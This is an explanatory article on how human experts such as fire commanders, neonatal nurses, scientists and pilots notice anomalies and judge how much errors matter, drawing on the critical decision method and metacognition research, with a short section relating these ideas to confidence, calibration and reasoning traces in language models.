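# Human expert anomaly detection and self-monitoring in language models

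## What are anomaly detection and self-monitoring?

An anomaly is something in a situation, or something missing from it, that does not fit what a person expected. Experienced nurses, fire commanders and pilots often notice anomalies early, sometimes before they can say what is wrong. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1980s, largely by interviewing people about real emergencies. Self-monitoring is checking one's own work, including both the situation and one's judgement of it. More recently, researchers have asked whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do anything similar.

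Any worker may need to ask whether a situation is unusual, whether their own judgement is wrong, and how much an error would matter. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others, even in something as small as setting an alarm. On Saturday night, a person sets a phone alarm and doesn't hear the usual chime. The silence is an anomaly, but the alarm is set correctly and nothing on Sunday depends on it. On Sunday night, the chime sounds as usual. The person feels sure they 've set the alarm for five in the morning, but they've set it for five in the afternoon and have a flight at eight the next morning. Someone who checks the alarm only when something seems unusual would check it on Saturday but not on Sunday, when the mistake could make them miss their flight.

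The stakes of a judgement depend on how much harm an error would do, whether that harm could be reversed, and whether anyone would catch the error in time. For example, Sunday's mistake does almost no harm if a travelling companion has also set an alarm.

Skill at spotting an odd situation does not seem to bring skill at spotting one's own faulty judgement. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Gary Klein had mostly studied professionals whose intuition worked. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they concluded together that experts who recognise an anomaly are detecting a broken pattern in the world outside them. They found no comparable ability in experts to tell their own sound intuitions from unsound ones, since both feel much the same.

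### Detecting a problem and diagnosing it

Problem detection is the point at which a person first becomes concerned that events are going wrong. The person identifies the problem when they can specify it, and diagnoses it when they can explain its cause. A driver who feels that something is wrong with the car has detected a problem. The driver identifies it by working out that the car pulls to the left, and diagnoses it by finding the soft tyre. All of this may happen in a single glance, and sometimes the diagnosis is unnecessary, since the driver can pull over without one.

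People who detect an anomaly and become concerned may look for more information, watch more closely, tell a colleague or act at once. They may also explain the anomaly away and carry on, so a worker can notice it and still end up in an accident.

Psychologists have written much more about diagnosis and solution than about detection, partly because experimenters usually give participants a problem and measure what they do with it. In one puzzle that Kahneman and Klein discuss, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, and a quick check exposes the mistake, because a ten-cent ball and a $1.10 bat come to $1.20. Even so, about half the students at top American universities got it wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

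That is good evidence about self-checking but none about detection, because every participant knew from the start that there was a sum to do. The puzzle can't show whether the same students would have spotted a wrong total on a receipt that nobody had asked them to examine.

Detection can be studied in the laboratory. Kahneman and Klein point out that researchers in Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, have also tested professionals in realistic simulators, where an experimenter can introduce a problem without warning. But simulators are expensive, and the cases of most interest are rare and dangerous, so much of the evidence comes from asking people afterwards.

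### The critical decision method

Researchers mainly question experts using the critical decision method, a structured interview that Klein and his colleagues developed with fire commanders. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), written for the US Army, sets out the procedure.

The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident. It should be a real, out-of-the-ordinary case, preferably from the last three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed or the expert made a mistake. Routine work reveals little about expertise, since any trained person can do it. Klein and MacGregor looked for cases between the routine and the novel, which demand enough expertise for an observer to see it. Studying such incidents rules out the common laboratory technique of asking people to think aloud as they work, because nobody can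 schedule a non-routine fire and few commanders would agree to narrate their decisions while fighting one.

Next the expert tells the whole story, with as little interruption as possible. In the study of urban fire commanders, the account began when the alarm came in. Letting experts finish makes the interviewer a listener rather than an interrogator and preserves the experts' own emphasis. The interviewer and expert then go back over the story to build a timeline, often with a sketch map, that records the order and length of events and the information available at each stage. This second pass exposes contradictions and tends to bring back details the expert left out the first time, as eyewitness researchers had already reported.

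The interviewer marks the decision points on the timeline, the moments when the expert could have acted differently. An alternative counts even if the expert never considered it, as long as another officer, perhaps a less experienced one, might have taken it. This rule matters because experts often report having seen only one option.

The interviewer asks the detailed questions last, and they concentrate on what the expert noticed. In one fire, the commander had used the colour of the smoke to judge the heat of the blaze. The interviewer also asks which earlier incidents came to mind. One commander had ordered a crowd to move back after remembering a billboard that crashed into the street when its supports burned through. Other questions cover information the expert wanted but lacked, and errors a novice would have made at the same point. Hypothetical questions, such as what would have happened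 if the commander had not acted, are among the more useful because they reveal expectations that people seldom mention because they find them obvious.

The researchers use the answers to compile an inventory of cues and a record of how the expert's understanding changed. Klein and MacGregor separate elaborations, in which new information fills in the existing picture, from shifts, in which the expert drops one set of goals for another. For example, a commander makes a shift when he realises that a fire is too advanced to put out and turns to evacuating the residents. Shifts are the part of the record most relevant to studying problem detection. One inventory of cues, drawn from interviews with paramedics, listed signs of a heart attack that come before the standard symptoms, and it became the basis of a training video.

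Such accounts may be only partly reliable. Klein and MacGregor found that people remembered critical incidents well even after a year, which they attribute partly to how often the experts had thought and talked about them. But a story may also grow tidier with each telling. They also warn that vivid events come to mind more easily, which biases the choice of incident. The researchers most want to learn the cues behind rapid recognition, but these proved especially hard to elicit because the experts had never been fully conscious of them.

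Kahneman and Klein describe how some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers asked the nurses about specific incidents and compiled a list of the cues they had used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which makes the list more credible but does not show how often each cue appears in babies who turn out to be healthy.

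That gap exists because interviewers collect incidents in which something happened. Their accounts include few occasions when an expert felt uneasy and nothing was wrong, so researchers can't calculate a false alarm rate from them. Researchers who use the method therefore treat the accounts as a source of hypotheses about how experts notice trouble, which they then need other kinds of studies to test.

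### Monitoring and control

Research on how people assess their own thinking, or metacognition, developed separately and mostly in the laboratory. Nelson and Narens (1990) set out its standard framework in *Metamemory*. They divide thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of that work. They compare the flow of information between the levels to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. The meta-level receives information about how the work is going (monitoring, or listening) and starts, continues, changes or stops the work (control, or speaking).

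*Metacognitive aspects of memory* (Koriat, 2007) uses the example of a student preparing for an examination. Reading and memorising a chapter belong to the object level. The student's judgement that they have learned the chapter is monitoring, and closing the book because of that judgement is control.

Sensible control cannot make up for inaccurate monitoring. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students were told to study each item on a list until they were sure they would recall it, but on the test they recalled 49%. They seem to have followed the instruction but misjudged how well they had learned the items. (They had only one chance to study each item, and might have done better with repeated sessions.) Monitoring also consists of several abilities. People's judgements of how hard something will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know a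 fact they can't currently recall are only weakly related, so a person may be good at one and poor at another.

Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own thinking as data that need explaining. They compare introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer might take the image at face value, while a student of optics examines the telescope itself to learn what it shows accurately and what it distorts. Even a distorted report matters, because the person acts on it.

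Their monitoring is narrower than self-monitoring as defined above. It covers only the state of one's own thinking, and so only the question of whether one's judgement is wrong. It doesn't include a nurse noticing that a baby's colour is off, because the nurse is watching the baby. The stakes mainly affect control, since the same small doubt may justify stopping an operation but not rereading an email.

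### Language models

A language model is a neural network, which is a large set of simple computing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the first and largest stage of training, the text comes from books, web pages and computer code, and each adjustment raises the probability of the token that came next. This stage doesn't explicitly teach the network to check its work, but a network that predicts text well must have learned many patterns in what people write about, including how they write about mistakes.

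Developers then train the model with rewards. The model produces answers, people or automatic checkers score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's resulting habits depend on the scoring. If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, the training favors guessing, because a guess is sometimes right.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links these intermediate steps to marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. A trace can include doubts, checks and changes of plan, which can make it look like a record of monitoring and control. Nelson and Narens's caution about introspection seems to apply here too. A trace is evidence about the process that produced the answer, but it may give a distorted view of it.

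An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, such as running programs, editing files or sending messages. Agents make all three questions practical. An agent tidying a database may find an empty table that should hold thousands of rows, without anyone having asked it about the table. The stakes also change because people have less opportunity to step in before an autonomous system's failure does harm, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

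Research on self-monitoring in language models relies on a few measures. Confidence is the probability that an answer is right, as stated by the model or computed from its outputs. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the question has no answer as asked. In Nelson and Narens's terms, confidence comes from monitoring, and abstention is a form of control.

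Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models; many studies apply the word to a model that only revises its answer after feedback. They also write that a medical system may need to say "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts, when key information about the patient is missing, or when the question falls outside the system's scope. The first two are facts about the case and the third is a limit of the system, but a clinician can't tell from a bare "I don't know" which one applies. In all three situations someone has already asked a question, whereas the neonatal nurses' skill lay partly in becoming concerned about a baby before anyone had asked.

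## How do experts notice that a situation is off-pattern?

Experts handle most emergencies by recognising them. A fire commander who arrives at a burning house has usually seen many others, and knows at a glance what kind of fire it is and what to do about it. The commander also knows from experience how such a fire should behave, so one that behaves differently stands out.

### Recognising the typical case

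Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied how fire commanders choose a course of action when they have almost no time. They interviewed 26 commanders, who had been fighting fires for 23 years on average, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points in these incidents where the commander could have acted differently.

The commanders described weighing one option against another at fewer than 12% of the decision points, although the researchers had expected to hear about difficult decisions. At 127 decision points, just over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as typical and took the action that went with it. The commanders estimated that most of these decisions took less than a minute.

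Klein and colleagues named this recognition-primed decision making. The commander matches the scene to a prototype, which is a general picture of a house fire, for example, formed from so many past fires that the individual ones have blurred together. The prototype supplies the likely causes, the usual response and expectancies, which are beliefs about what should happen next if the commander has read the situation correctly. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the usual response and looks for problems.

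In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass was hanging from the supports of a road sign. The commander thought of the standard harness, pictured his crew turning her over to fasten it from the front, and rejected it as too dangerous. He rejected a second standard strap for the same reason. Then he thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. All this took under a minute, and he never compared two options. The belt was too big for her and she slipped through it, but luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised later that a plain rope would have been better.

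The finding that commanders rarely compared options is more convincing because the interviewers pressed first for signs of deliberate comparison and looked for other descriptions only when they found none. But the coding involved a good deal of inference. The researchers sometimes had to suggest the alternative that made a moment count as a decision point, and they didn't formally check whether separate coders would classify the decisions the same way. A commander who remembers only one option may also have weighed others without being aware of it.

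Recognition also depends on experience with similar situations. The local firefighters deliberated much more, usually in groups, during a week-long blaze at an oil pumping station that was unlike anything they had fought before.

### When the pattern breaks

At three of the 156 decision points, the commander acted because the situation did not match the expected pattern. In one, an officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back and turned a hose on it. The water had less effect than it should have. He backed off, tried again, and began to notice that the house was very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute of their leaving, the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement.

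The researchers thought the officer had probably noticed a broken pattern, though he credited a "sixth sense". In the fires he knew, heat, noise and the effect of water went together, and in this one they didn't. If the researchers were right, his knowledge of ordinary fires saved the crew. Someone who had never fought a house fire would have felt the same heat and heard the same quiet without finding the combination odd.

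This is the researchers' interpretation of one man's memory, and the study has only three such decision points, so it is much better evidence about how experts recognise typical situations than about how they notice exceptions. The interpretation fits the rest of the model, though. Later versions include an explicit check on whether events violate expectancies, and a commander who finds that they do reassesses the situation.

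A fire at a plastics factory shows the check in more detail. The commander had trained hoses on the source of the smoke. If the water was reaching the seat of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. After about half a minute it hadn't, and he began to suspect the fire was burning further inside. He sent men to the roof to let out heat, and they reported that one section felt spongy. Because every roof feels spongy to someone inexperienced, he went up to feel it himself, and then ordered the men off the roof.

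The missing white smoke was a negative cue, an expected event that doesn't happen. Nothing in the scene marks a negative cue, so to notice it the commander had to know what should have appeared and roughly when.

### The baby with mottled skin

Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) shifted from studying decisions to studying problem detection. They selected 52 incidents from earlier interview studies and added eight new interviews, five with wildland firefighters who had recently had to consider retreating and three with surgeons who remove gallbladders through small incisions. An enlarged version of the study, published six years later, drew on a pool of more than 1,000 incidents involving nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers, fire commanders and others.

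The team did not code the incidents or count how often each kind of cue appeared. They also favoured incidents with subtle cues, since obvious ones need little explaining. Their conclusions are therefore hypotheses drawn from selected cases, but the cases still show in detail what a theory of noticing has to explain.

The best-known example is Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's 1993 study of the neonatal nurses from the previous section, who had an unexplained ability to spot infections. The study included 22 nurses with an average of 13 years' experience, according to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, a later study of firefighters.

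One of the nurses was supervising a trainee who had nearly finished her orientation. Near the end of a shift, the nurse walked past an incubator and the baby inside caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. His chart showed an unstable temperature, and his heel was still bleeding from a blood sample taken several minutes earlier. When the nurse asked how he was doing, the trainee said he seemed kind of sleepy. The nurse immediately fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered tests. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

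The trainee noticed the baby's temperature fall at each of four readings, but each time she took the drop as a sign that the baby was cold and turned up the heat in the incubator. The nurse saw the four readings as a trend, considered it alongside the skin, the bleeding and the sleepiness, and recognized that the baby was sick. The trainee's casual remark was also evidence, because a baby whose drowsiness is obvious to a beginner may be very lethargic.

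### What experts draw on

Part of the skill is perceptual. Experienced people can tell mottled skin from pale skin, or a weakened roof from a springy one, often without being able to describe the difference. But the trainee could probably have told normal skin from mottled skin if asked. Klein's team thought the difficulty in most of their incidents was understanding what a visible sign meant.

The meaning of a sign often depends on other signs. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) studied how nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a premature baby's bowel. Its early signs include a swelling belly and partly digested milk left in the stomach. But almost any baby in intensive care will show one of these at some point, often just because its digestion is immature. The nurses had learned to check the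 baby's history in its chart for a harmless explanation of each sign, and to watch for the other signs that should follow if the disease was developing.

Firefighters make similar inferences. The thirty officers in Britain and Nigeria interviewed for *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* used 41 different cues, some of which had nothing to do with flames or smoke. One Nigerian crew commander inferred that a fire was not an easy one because bystanders had tried and failed to put it out before his crew arrived.

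Expectancies can also show that an alarm is false. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of an American cruiser received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet anti-ship missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship, but then noticed that no other ship was reporting the missile, although every ship in the area should have detected it and warned the rest. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, and there was in fact no missile. He had turned his main attention elsewhere but kept up his defences in case he was mistaken.

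Patients and machines can deteriorate so gradually that no single reading looks alarming, as the trainee's four temperatures show. Experts therefore watch how fast things are changing and whether the change is speeding up. They may also set themselves a deadline. One wildland firefighter described starting an imaginary egg timer when a job was going more slowly than expected, and withdrawing if conditions kept getting worse. A surgeon gave himself five more minutes to identify the duct he was looking for before switching to open surgery, which would let him see and feel the anatomy directly. Because both men decided in advance how much lack of progress they would accept, they could change course without first feeling that their judgement was wrong.

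Understanding what causes what helps experts recognize that a sign is strange. A nurse caring for a baby born at 25 or 26 weeks noticed fine tremors on one side of its body and thought they might be seizures. The doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors were stronger, and the baby's blood oxygen fell each time they occurred. The baby was also thrusting its tongue slightly, as if sucking. Babies that premature don't normally have a sucking reflex, so a movement that would have been reassuring in an older baby made her more worried. On the third night she persuaded a doctor to order tests, which found severe bleeding.

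Experts need the same kind of understanding of their instruments. Another nurse received an unusually large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaky. Large babies are prone to low blood sugar, and this one appeared to have it. A quick test strip showed a level between 45 and 90, and only a reading below 45 would have called for a laboratory test. The nurse didn't believe the reading, so she repeated the test several times, wondering whether she had left the blood on the strip for too short a time or rinsed it with water at the wrong temperature. Finally she asked a visiting laboratory worker to test the baby properly, and the result was 25.

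She was right, but her reasoning deserves some caution because she explained away evidence against her theory, as people fixated on a mistaken theory do. In her favour, she had a list of specific ways the strip could fail and a second test that could have proved her wrong.

The team used "stance" to mean how actively a person is looking for trouble. Skilled weather forecasters, for example, start a shift by looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather they will need to watch. Less skilled forecasters often just try to produce the best forecast they can. In about half of the neonatal incidents, the nurse was already alert, which helped her see what the early signs meant. The other incidents show that vigilance isn't always necessary. The team had no comparable figure for problems that nurses missed, so they couldn't say how much vigilance helped.

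Stance and knowledge work partly by directing attention. People can look straight at something and fail to see it if they don't expect it or if it has no bearing on their task. An expert knows which few things to keep checking and the downside of each check. A surgeon who stops to run a test prolongs the operation, and a firefighter who asks for an update over the radio may keep someone else from sending an urgent message.

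### Adding up signs or changing the story

These abilities could work together in more than one way. The older account is Cowan's (1986) description of how people in organisations come to recognise problems. *Nurses' Problem Detection of Infection Risk* (Gregg, 2015) summarises it in three stages. First, a problem develops unnoticed. Next, a person scanning the environment compares it with what it should be, and once a change arouses enough concern to cross a threshold, the person classifies it as a problem or not. Finally, the person searches for an explanation. In Klein's team's description of this account, discrepancies add up like water filling a bucket until it overflows.

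They thought Cowan had made the first step too easy. Discrepancies can't add up until someone recognizes them as discrepancies, and the trainee saw four falling temperatures without recognizing any of them as a sign of infection. They also read Cowan as saying that people compare what they observe with what they want, but they thought the comparison that mattered was with what people expect. A known fever, for example, is unwelcome but expected. If a very sick patient's readings suddenly become perfect, the change is welcome but unexpected, and it might mean a sensor has come loose.

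Their alternative starts from sensemaking, the effort to understand a situation, often after a surprise. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) describes it as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A frame is the story or schema a person currently uses to make sense of events, and it determines what they look for and what counts as evidence. A person who meets something that doesn't fit may elaborate the frame, question it, preserve it by explaining the misfit away, compare it with another, replace it, or look for a frame if none is available. In this data/frame account, problem detection begins when a person starts to question the frame.

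Sieck and colleagues developed the model partly by giving Army information specialists series of short reports based on real peacekeeping operations in Bosnia. In one series, an unresolved sewage problem in a refugee camp led to cholera, which spread when people moved to another camp. Both experts and novices looked for connections between the reports, including irrelevant ones the researchers had planted, which suggests that people readily build stories whether or not there is one to find. Across the whole project, experts were much more likely than novices to ask good questions about evidence that didn't fit.

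#### Is the data/frame account circular?

In the data/frame account, the nurse could see mottled skin as a warning only because she was ready to doubt that the baby was well. But until she saw the skin, she had no particular reason to doubt it. The team acknowledged this problem, which the Danish philosopher Harald Høffding had raised in 1889 as a general puzzle about how people can recognise something before they know what it is. They answered that in subtle cases, noticing the sign and rethinking the situation may be a single event. On this view, the nurse saw a baby who might be in trouble as soon as she noticed the skin, without first considering what it might mean.

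Experts may well experience the noticing and the doubt as one event, but if they are one event, the doubt can't have caused the noticing, which weakens the explanation. There is also a risk that no incident could count against the theory, because a researcher looking back can describe every success as a change of frame and every miss as a failure to change it.

Before the nurse reached the incubator, she already knew what early sepsis looks like and was in the habit of looking for babies who were getting worse. Researchers could measure or change either of these in advance, so they could test the claim that noticing depends on having another frame available. For example, they could teach half of a group of trainees the pattern of early sepsis, show all of them the same babies, and test separately whether they can tell mottled skin from normal skin. If the untaught trainees passed the skin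 test but still missed the sick babies, that would support the claim.

Klein's team proposed a test in which a person meets several minor anomalies and then one piece of evidence that flatly contradicts their current frame. If discrepancies simply add up, the earlier anomalies should make the person more likely to abandon the frame when the contradiction arrives. The team predicted instead that someone who has already explained away several anomalies would be more committed to the frame and harder to shift, until they suddenly abandon it. They left this prediction for others to test.

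Cowan's account can also explain more of the evidence than the team allowed. A sudden detection doesn't by itself rule out that experts add up signs, because some signs may count more than others. If experience has taught a nurse that mottled skin is a serious warning, that sign alone might take her over the threshold at first glance. This version of the theory still has to explain how she learned to give the sign so much weight, which the data/frame account addresses more fully.

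The team wrote that none of their cases fitted an accumulation of discrepancies, yet they also described incidents in which several anomalies together triggered detection, and granted that this was consistent with Cowan. Their preference for subtle cues probably made accumulation look rarer than it is. Even the nurse with the mottled baby, whose concern began with one look, had also noticed the temperature, the bleeding and the sleepiness by the time she fetched the doctor.

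### Two further studies of nurses

Adding up signs plays a larger role in Militello's study. She interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five with less experience about their correct suspicions, wrong hunches and missed cases, and drew three general rules. A nurse who notices one or two early signs in the gut becomes suspicious and looks for more. If she sees two or more, along with signs of infection such as a change in colour or activity, she usually calls a doctor or the nurse in charge. If she sees even one late sign, such as a discoloured belly, she calls the doctor at once.

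The first two rules depend on the kind of signs as well as their number, and one late sign can outweigh several early ones. The same sign could also appear at very different levels of concern. Nurses mentioned a swelling belly in 29% of the assessments at the first of four levels of concern, 44% at the third and 19% at the fourth. Because the tallies are grouped by level of concern and not by what happened to the baby, we can't tell from them how well a swelling belly separates sick babies from healthy ones.

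Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses. She suggested that her less experienced nurses weren't inexperienced enough, since all of them had at least two years in nursing. There were also only five of them, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. But nurses may also learn this pattern fairly quickly, which would make the gap between the instructor and the trainee less typical than it seems from the story.

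In an experiment, Gregg gave nurses written cases of patients with zero, one or three risk factors for a hospital infection. Time pressure made the nurses worse at detecting problems, and more risk factors generally helped, though nurses who weren't hurried needed only one. That is hard to explain by a slow build-up of evidence, unless the threshold was very low, but the benefit of extra risk factors suggests that nurses also added up the evidence to some extent. How much people rely on a single sign or on accumulated evidence may depend on how much time they have to think about what each sign means.

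Experience helped most once information had built up, when the more experienced nurses were more likely to name the problem correctly. Gregg concluded that detecting a problem and identifying it are distinct processes, though they can happen together. This supports the distinction that Klein's team had drawn from interviews. But asking nurses to judge a series of cases puts them on the lookout for trouble, so this kind of experiment can't show whether they would have stopped at the incubator unprompted.

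### Scientists meeting anomalies

Watching experts at work avoids some of the problems of asking them to remember. Trickett, Schunn and Trafton, in *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, filmed scientists analysing their own data. Two astronomers talked to each other as they worked on images of a ring-shaped galaxy for 53 minutes, and a physicist thought aloud for 15 minutes as he or she worked on the results of a computer model of a laser striking a pellet. For each feature the scientists noticed, the researchers recorded whether it was anomalous or expected and what the scientists did about it.

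Nine of the 27 features the astronomers noticed were anomalies, or about one every six minutes. The physicist noticed nine features, and four were anomalies, or about one every four minutes. These scientists paid more attention to anomalies than to expected features, although earlier laboratory research had suggested that scientists tend to ignore evidence against their theories. While looking at the same image, the astronomers came back to an anomaly 7.4 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for an expected feature. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2.

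The scientists also usually offered an explanation for an anomaly within moments, but rarely explained an expected feature. They then compared the anomaly with the surrounding data. After spotting an odd bend in the lines that showed how fast the galaxy's gas was moving, the astronomers checked whether the same thing happened elsewhere in the ring. They mostly tested their explanations against the image and seldom argued from theory. Botanists in an earlier experiment by Alberdi, Sleeman and Korpi did the opposite when given plants that didn't fit a classification, so this habit may depend on the task. The botanists were sorting specimens and received immediate feedback, whereas the astronomers could check their ideas only against the data.

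In several of the anomalies, something was missing. One astronomer wondered why there was no hydrogen in the northern part of the ring, and suggested that the observations hadn't covered a wide enough range of speeds to detect it. The physicist couldn't see a peak he expected, so he enlarged the display, suspecting that the peak was too small to show at that scale. Like the nurse with the test strip, both considered how the instrument or display might have hidden what they were looking for.

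The study covered only three scientists, and its method probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The researchers could count a feature as anomalous because a scientist had questioned it, so anomalies received extra attention partly by definition. They also recorded only what the scientists noticed, so the study can't show how many anomalies all three overlooked. And the scientists were free to puzzle over their data, while a nurse or a fire commander often isn't.

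They did, however, keep returning to anomalies. The physicist said he was pretty much done, then interrupted himself to go back to a growth pattern he had apparently already explained, and admitted he didn't understand it. The astronomers found a large mass of gas in which no stars seemed to be forming, failed to explain it and agreed to gloss over it. About 20 minutes later they were still returning to it, having proposed four more explanations, and were discussing whether the question justified collecting more data.

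## How do experts judge how much an error matters?

The astronomers had time to spend 20 minutes returning to a puzzling mass of gas. Operators in a nuclear control room can't give every anomaly that much attention, because there are always too many. Mumaw and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, studied operators at two plants with different control rooms. They found that the operators had little trouble detecting faint signals against a quiet background, but struggled to find the readings that mattered among many others that were changing for harmless reasons. This contradicts a common assumption, described by Roth in *Finishing the Interface Design*, that a plant in normal operation is quiet and that monitoring it mostly means staying alert for a rare signal.

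Some of this noise comes from faults the operators already know about. Equipment keeps failing, and engineers can repair much of it only when the plant next shuts down. Most of these faults don't endanger anyone, but they change what the instrument readings mean. If a pump is out of service, for example, the operator should expect no flow through its pipe, and a reading above zero would be abnormal. Operators therefore need to know what is currently broken, what is under repair and which sensors are unreliable. Those in the study also adapted the control room to make important readings stand out and to reduce meaningless changes. The researchers looked at ordinary operation, so their finding doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a dramatic emergency.

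### Where events are heading

An error's size is a poor guide to how much it matters. Amalberti (2013) points out in *Navigating Safety* that nobody expects drivers to keep to the exact centre of their lane, because roads are wide enough to leave room for recovery. Drifting by a foot matters far more on a narrow road with a lorry coming the other way than on a wide, empty one.

The driver also has to know whether the car is still drifting, and how fast. A fast, obvious drift is in one way safer, since it prompts a practised correction almost automatically. Amalberti argues that a slow drift is harder to correct because the driver has to pay deliberate attention to notice it.

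The margin of safety can shrink even when nothing has gone wrong. In an example from Klein's team, a rising wind puts wildland firefighters in greater danger even if no flames are near them. An expected safeguard that is missing has a similar effect. In both cases, the experts were judging how badly the next mishap could turn out.

In one of the team's incidents, from an American naval exercise, the commander of a cruiser was expecting a raid by about 40 aircraft. When six appeared about 250 miles away, he took them for the leading group and sent four of his own aircraft to intercept them. The six were a decoy, and more than 30 others then came in from a different direction. By the time the crew discovered them, it was too late to stop them at a safe distance. Noticing the second group on the radar took no special skill. The commander's misreading mattered because it used up the margin of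 distance, and so of time, that he needed to respond.

When there is plenty of time, the best response to a possible problem may be to wait. Amalberti describes air traffic controllers who often see that two aircraft may come into conflict but do nothing until the whole situation is on their screens, when a simple correction is more likely to work. A long delay would be reckless with the baby's sepsis, but Amalberti writes that a general practitioner who suspects cancer can usually arrange tests over one to three months without admitting the patient to hospital, because most cancers progress slowly.

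How long experts can safely wait also depends on whether the harm can be undone. Amalberti and a colleague studied emergency call staff at the Paris ambulance service. When staff saw a colleague's slips accumulating, they often waited several minutes before stepping in, and then began with small nudges. They seemed to accept that the group would drift towards danger, and to intervene while the drift was still reversible. But they may have waited because they were busy, reluctant to interrupt, or confident that someone else would fix the problem.

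### Deadlines set in advance

People absorbed in a task can easily let a safe delay become a dangerous one. The wildland firefighter with the imaginary egg timer and the surgeon with the five-minute limit, both from the previous section, guarded against this by deciding beforehand when to stop.

Looking for the duct a little longer would do the surgeon's patient little harm, but cutting the wrong one could cause a serious injury. Switching to open surgery at the first difficulty would also have a downside, because it requires a much larger incision. A five-minute limit gave him a reasonable chance to complete the less invasive operation, but kept him from searching indefinitely until he might persuade himself to cut. He could also learn from a failed search, because if an experienced surgeon still can't find the duct after five more minutes, the anatomy is probably unusual or hard to see.

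The firefighter's limit was less strict, since it also depended on how conditions changed. He had to set the timer according to the escape route as well as the fire. Crews retreat to safety zones, such as roads or ground that has already burned, and a crew that waits until the danger is certain may no longer be able to reach one. If it leaves too early, it loses some time and perhaps some forest, but it can go back. Retreating also has risks, since a safety zone may be out of radio contact.

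Aviation applies the same idea more formally. Pilots under pressure tend to stick to their original plan, such as landing in worsening weather, and AVweb's *Why Smart Pilots Crash* recommends setting firm limits before the flight. For *Error Management Training*, Thomas and Petrilli (2004) interviewed 14 experienced flying instructors and training captains, whose ways of avoiding errors included "gates". A gate is a point by which the aircraft must meet set conditions. For example, if it isn't at the right speed by a certain height, the crew abandons the landing and goes round again.

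A limit set in advance helps only if it is well chosen and the person keeps to it. The surgeon and the firefighter described their own habits, and Klein's team had no record of how often either man kept to his limit or whether his patients or crews did better as a result.

### Letting harmless errors pass

Amalberti, a French doctor and psychologist who once headed human factors for Europe's aviation authorities, developed a broader claim, partly with his colleague Wioland. They argue that experts try to reach their goal while keeping control of the situation, and save their attention for errors that threaten that control rather than trying to avoid or correct every error. Experts leave some errors alone because they have no consequences, such as forgetting to turn off an office light. Other errors work out as well as the original plan. For example, a driver who misses a turning may take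 the next street.

In support, Amalberti cites error rates among competent people. Observers on more than 3,000 airline flights recorded about two errors an hour. He puts the rate as high as ten an hour when people are relaxed and inattentive, and at about half an error an hour when the work is demanding. Yet he argues that people lose control in the demanding situations, because avoiding errors takes so much effort that they have too little attention left to catch the few they make. The figures are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it. Difficult situations could make people both more careful and more likely to lose control, without the extra care causing the loss of control.

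There is better evidence that catching errors matters more than avoiding them. Amalberti describes research on students solving mathematical problems, in which the proportion of errors a student caught predicted success, but the number they made did not. He also cites a study of 84,730 surgical patients in the United States. Complications were about equally common in all the hospitals, but death rates ranged from 3.9% to 6.9%. Patients with a major complication were about twice as likely to die of it in the hospitals with high death rates. That difference could reflect staffing and equipment as much as anyone's skill at judging which complications were urgent.

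According to Amalberti, people catch 70% to 80% of their own errors, usually very soon after making them. They catch about 90% of slips in routine work but only 20% of errors that come from not knowing enough, which he considers the most dangerous kind. This makes it hard to save attention for the errors that matter most, because people are least likely to notice them.

Airlines also send observers on routine flights to record crews' errors. Thomas and Petrilli report from these audits that crews make between one and five errors on an average flight, and that the vast majority have no consequences. The crews failed to detect up to half of their errors, and pilots can't decide to tolerate an error they haven't noticed. So although the large share of harmless errors is often taken as support for Amalberti's view, it doesn't show that pilots decide to tolerate errors. To show that, an observer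 would have to record which errors a pilot noticed, which of those the pilot left alone, and why.

The instructors and captains Thomas and Petrilli interviewed talked about accepting errors and not dwelling on them. A pilot can accept having made a mistake and still correct it. The advice may be mainly about staying focused on the flight afterwards.

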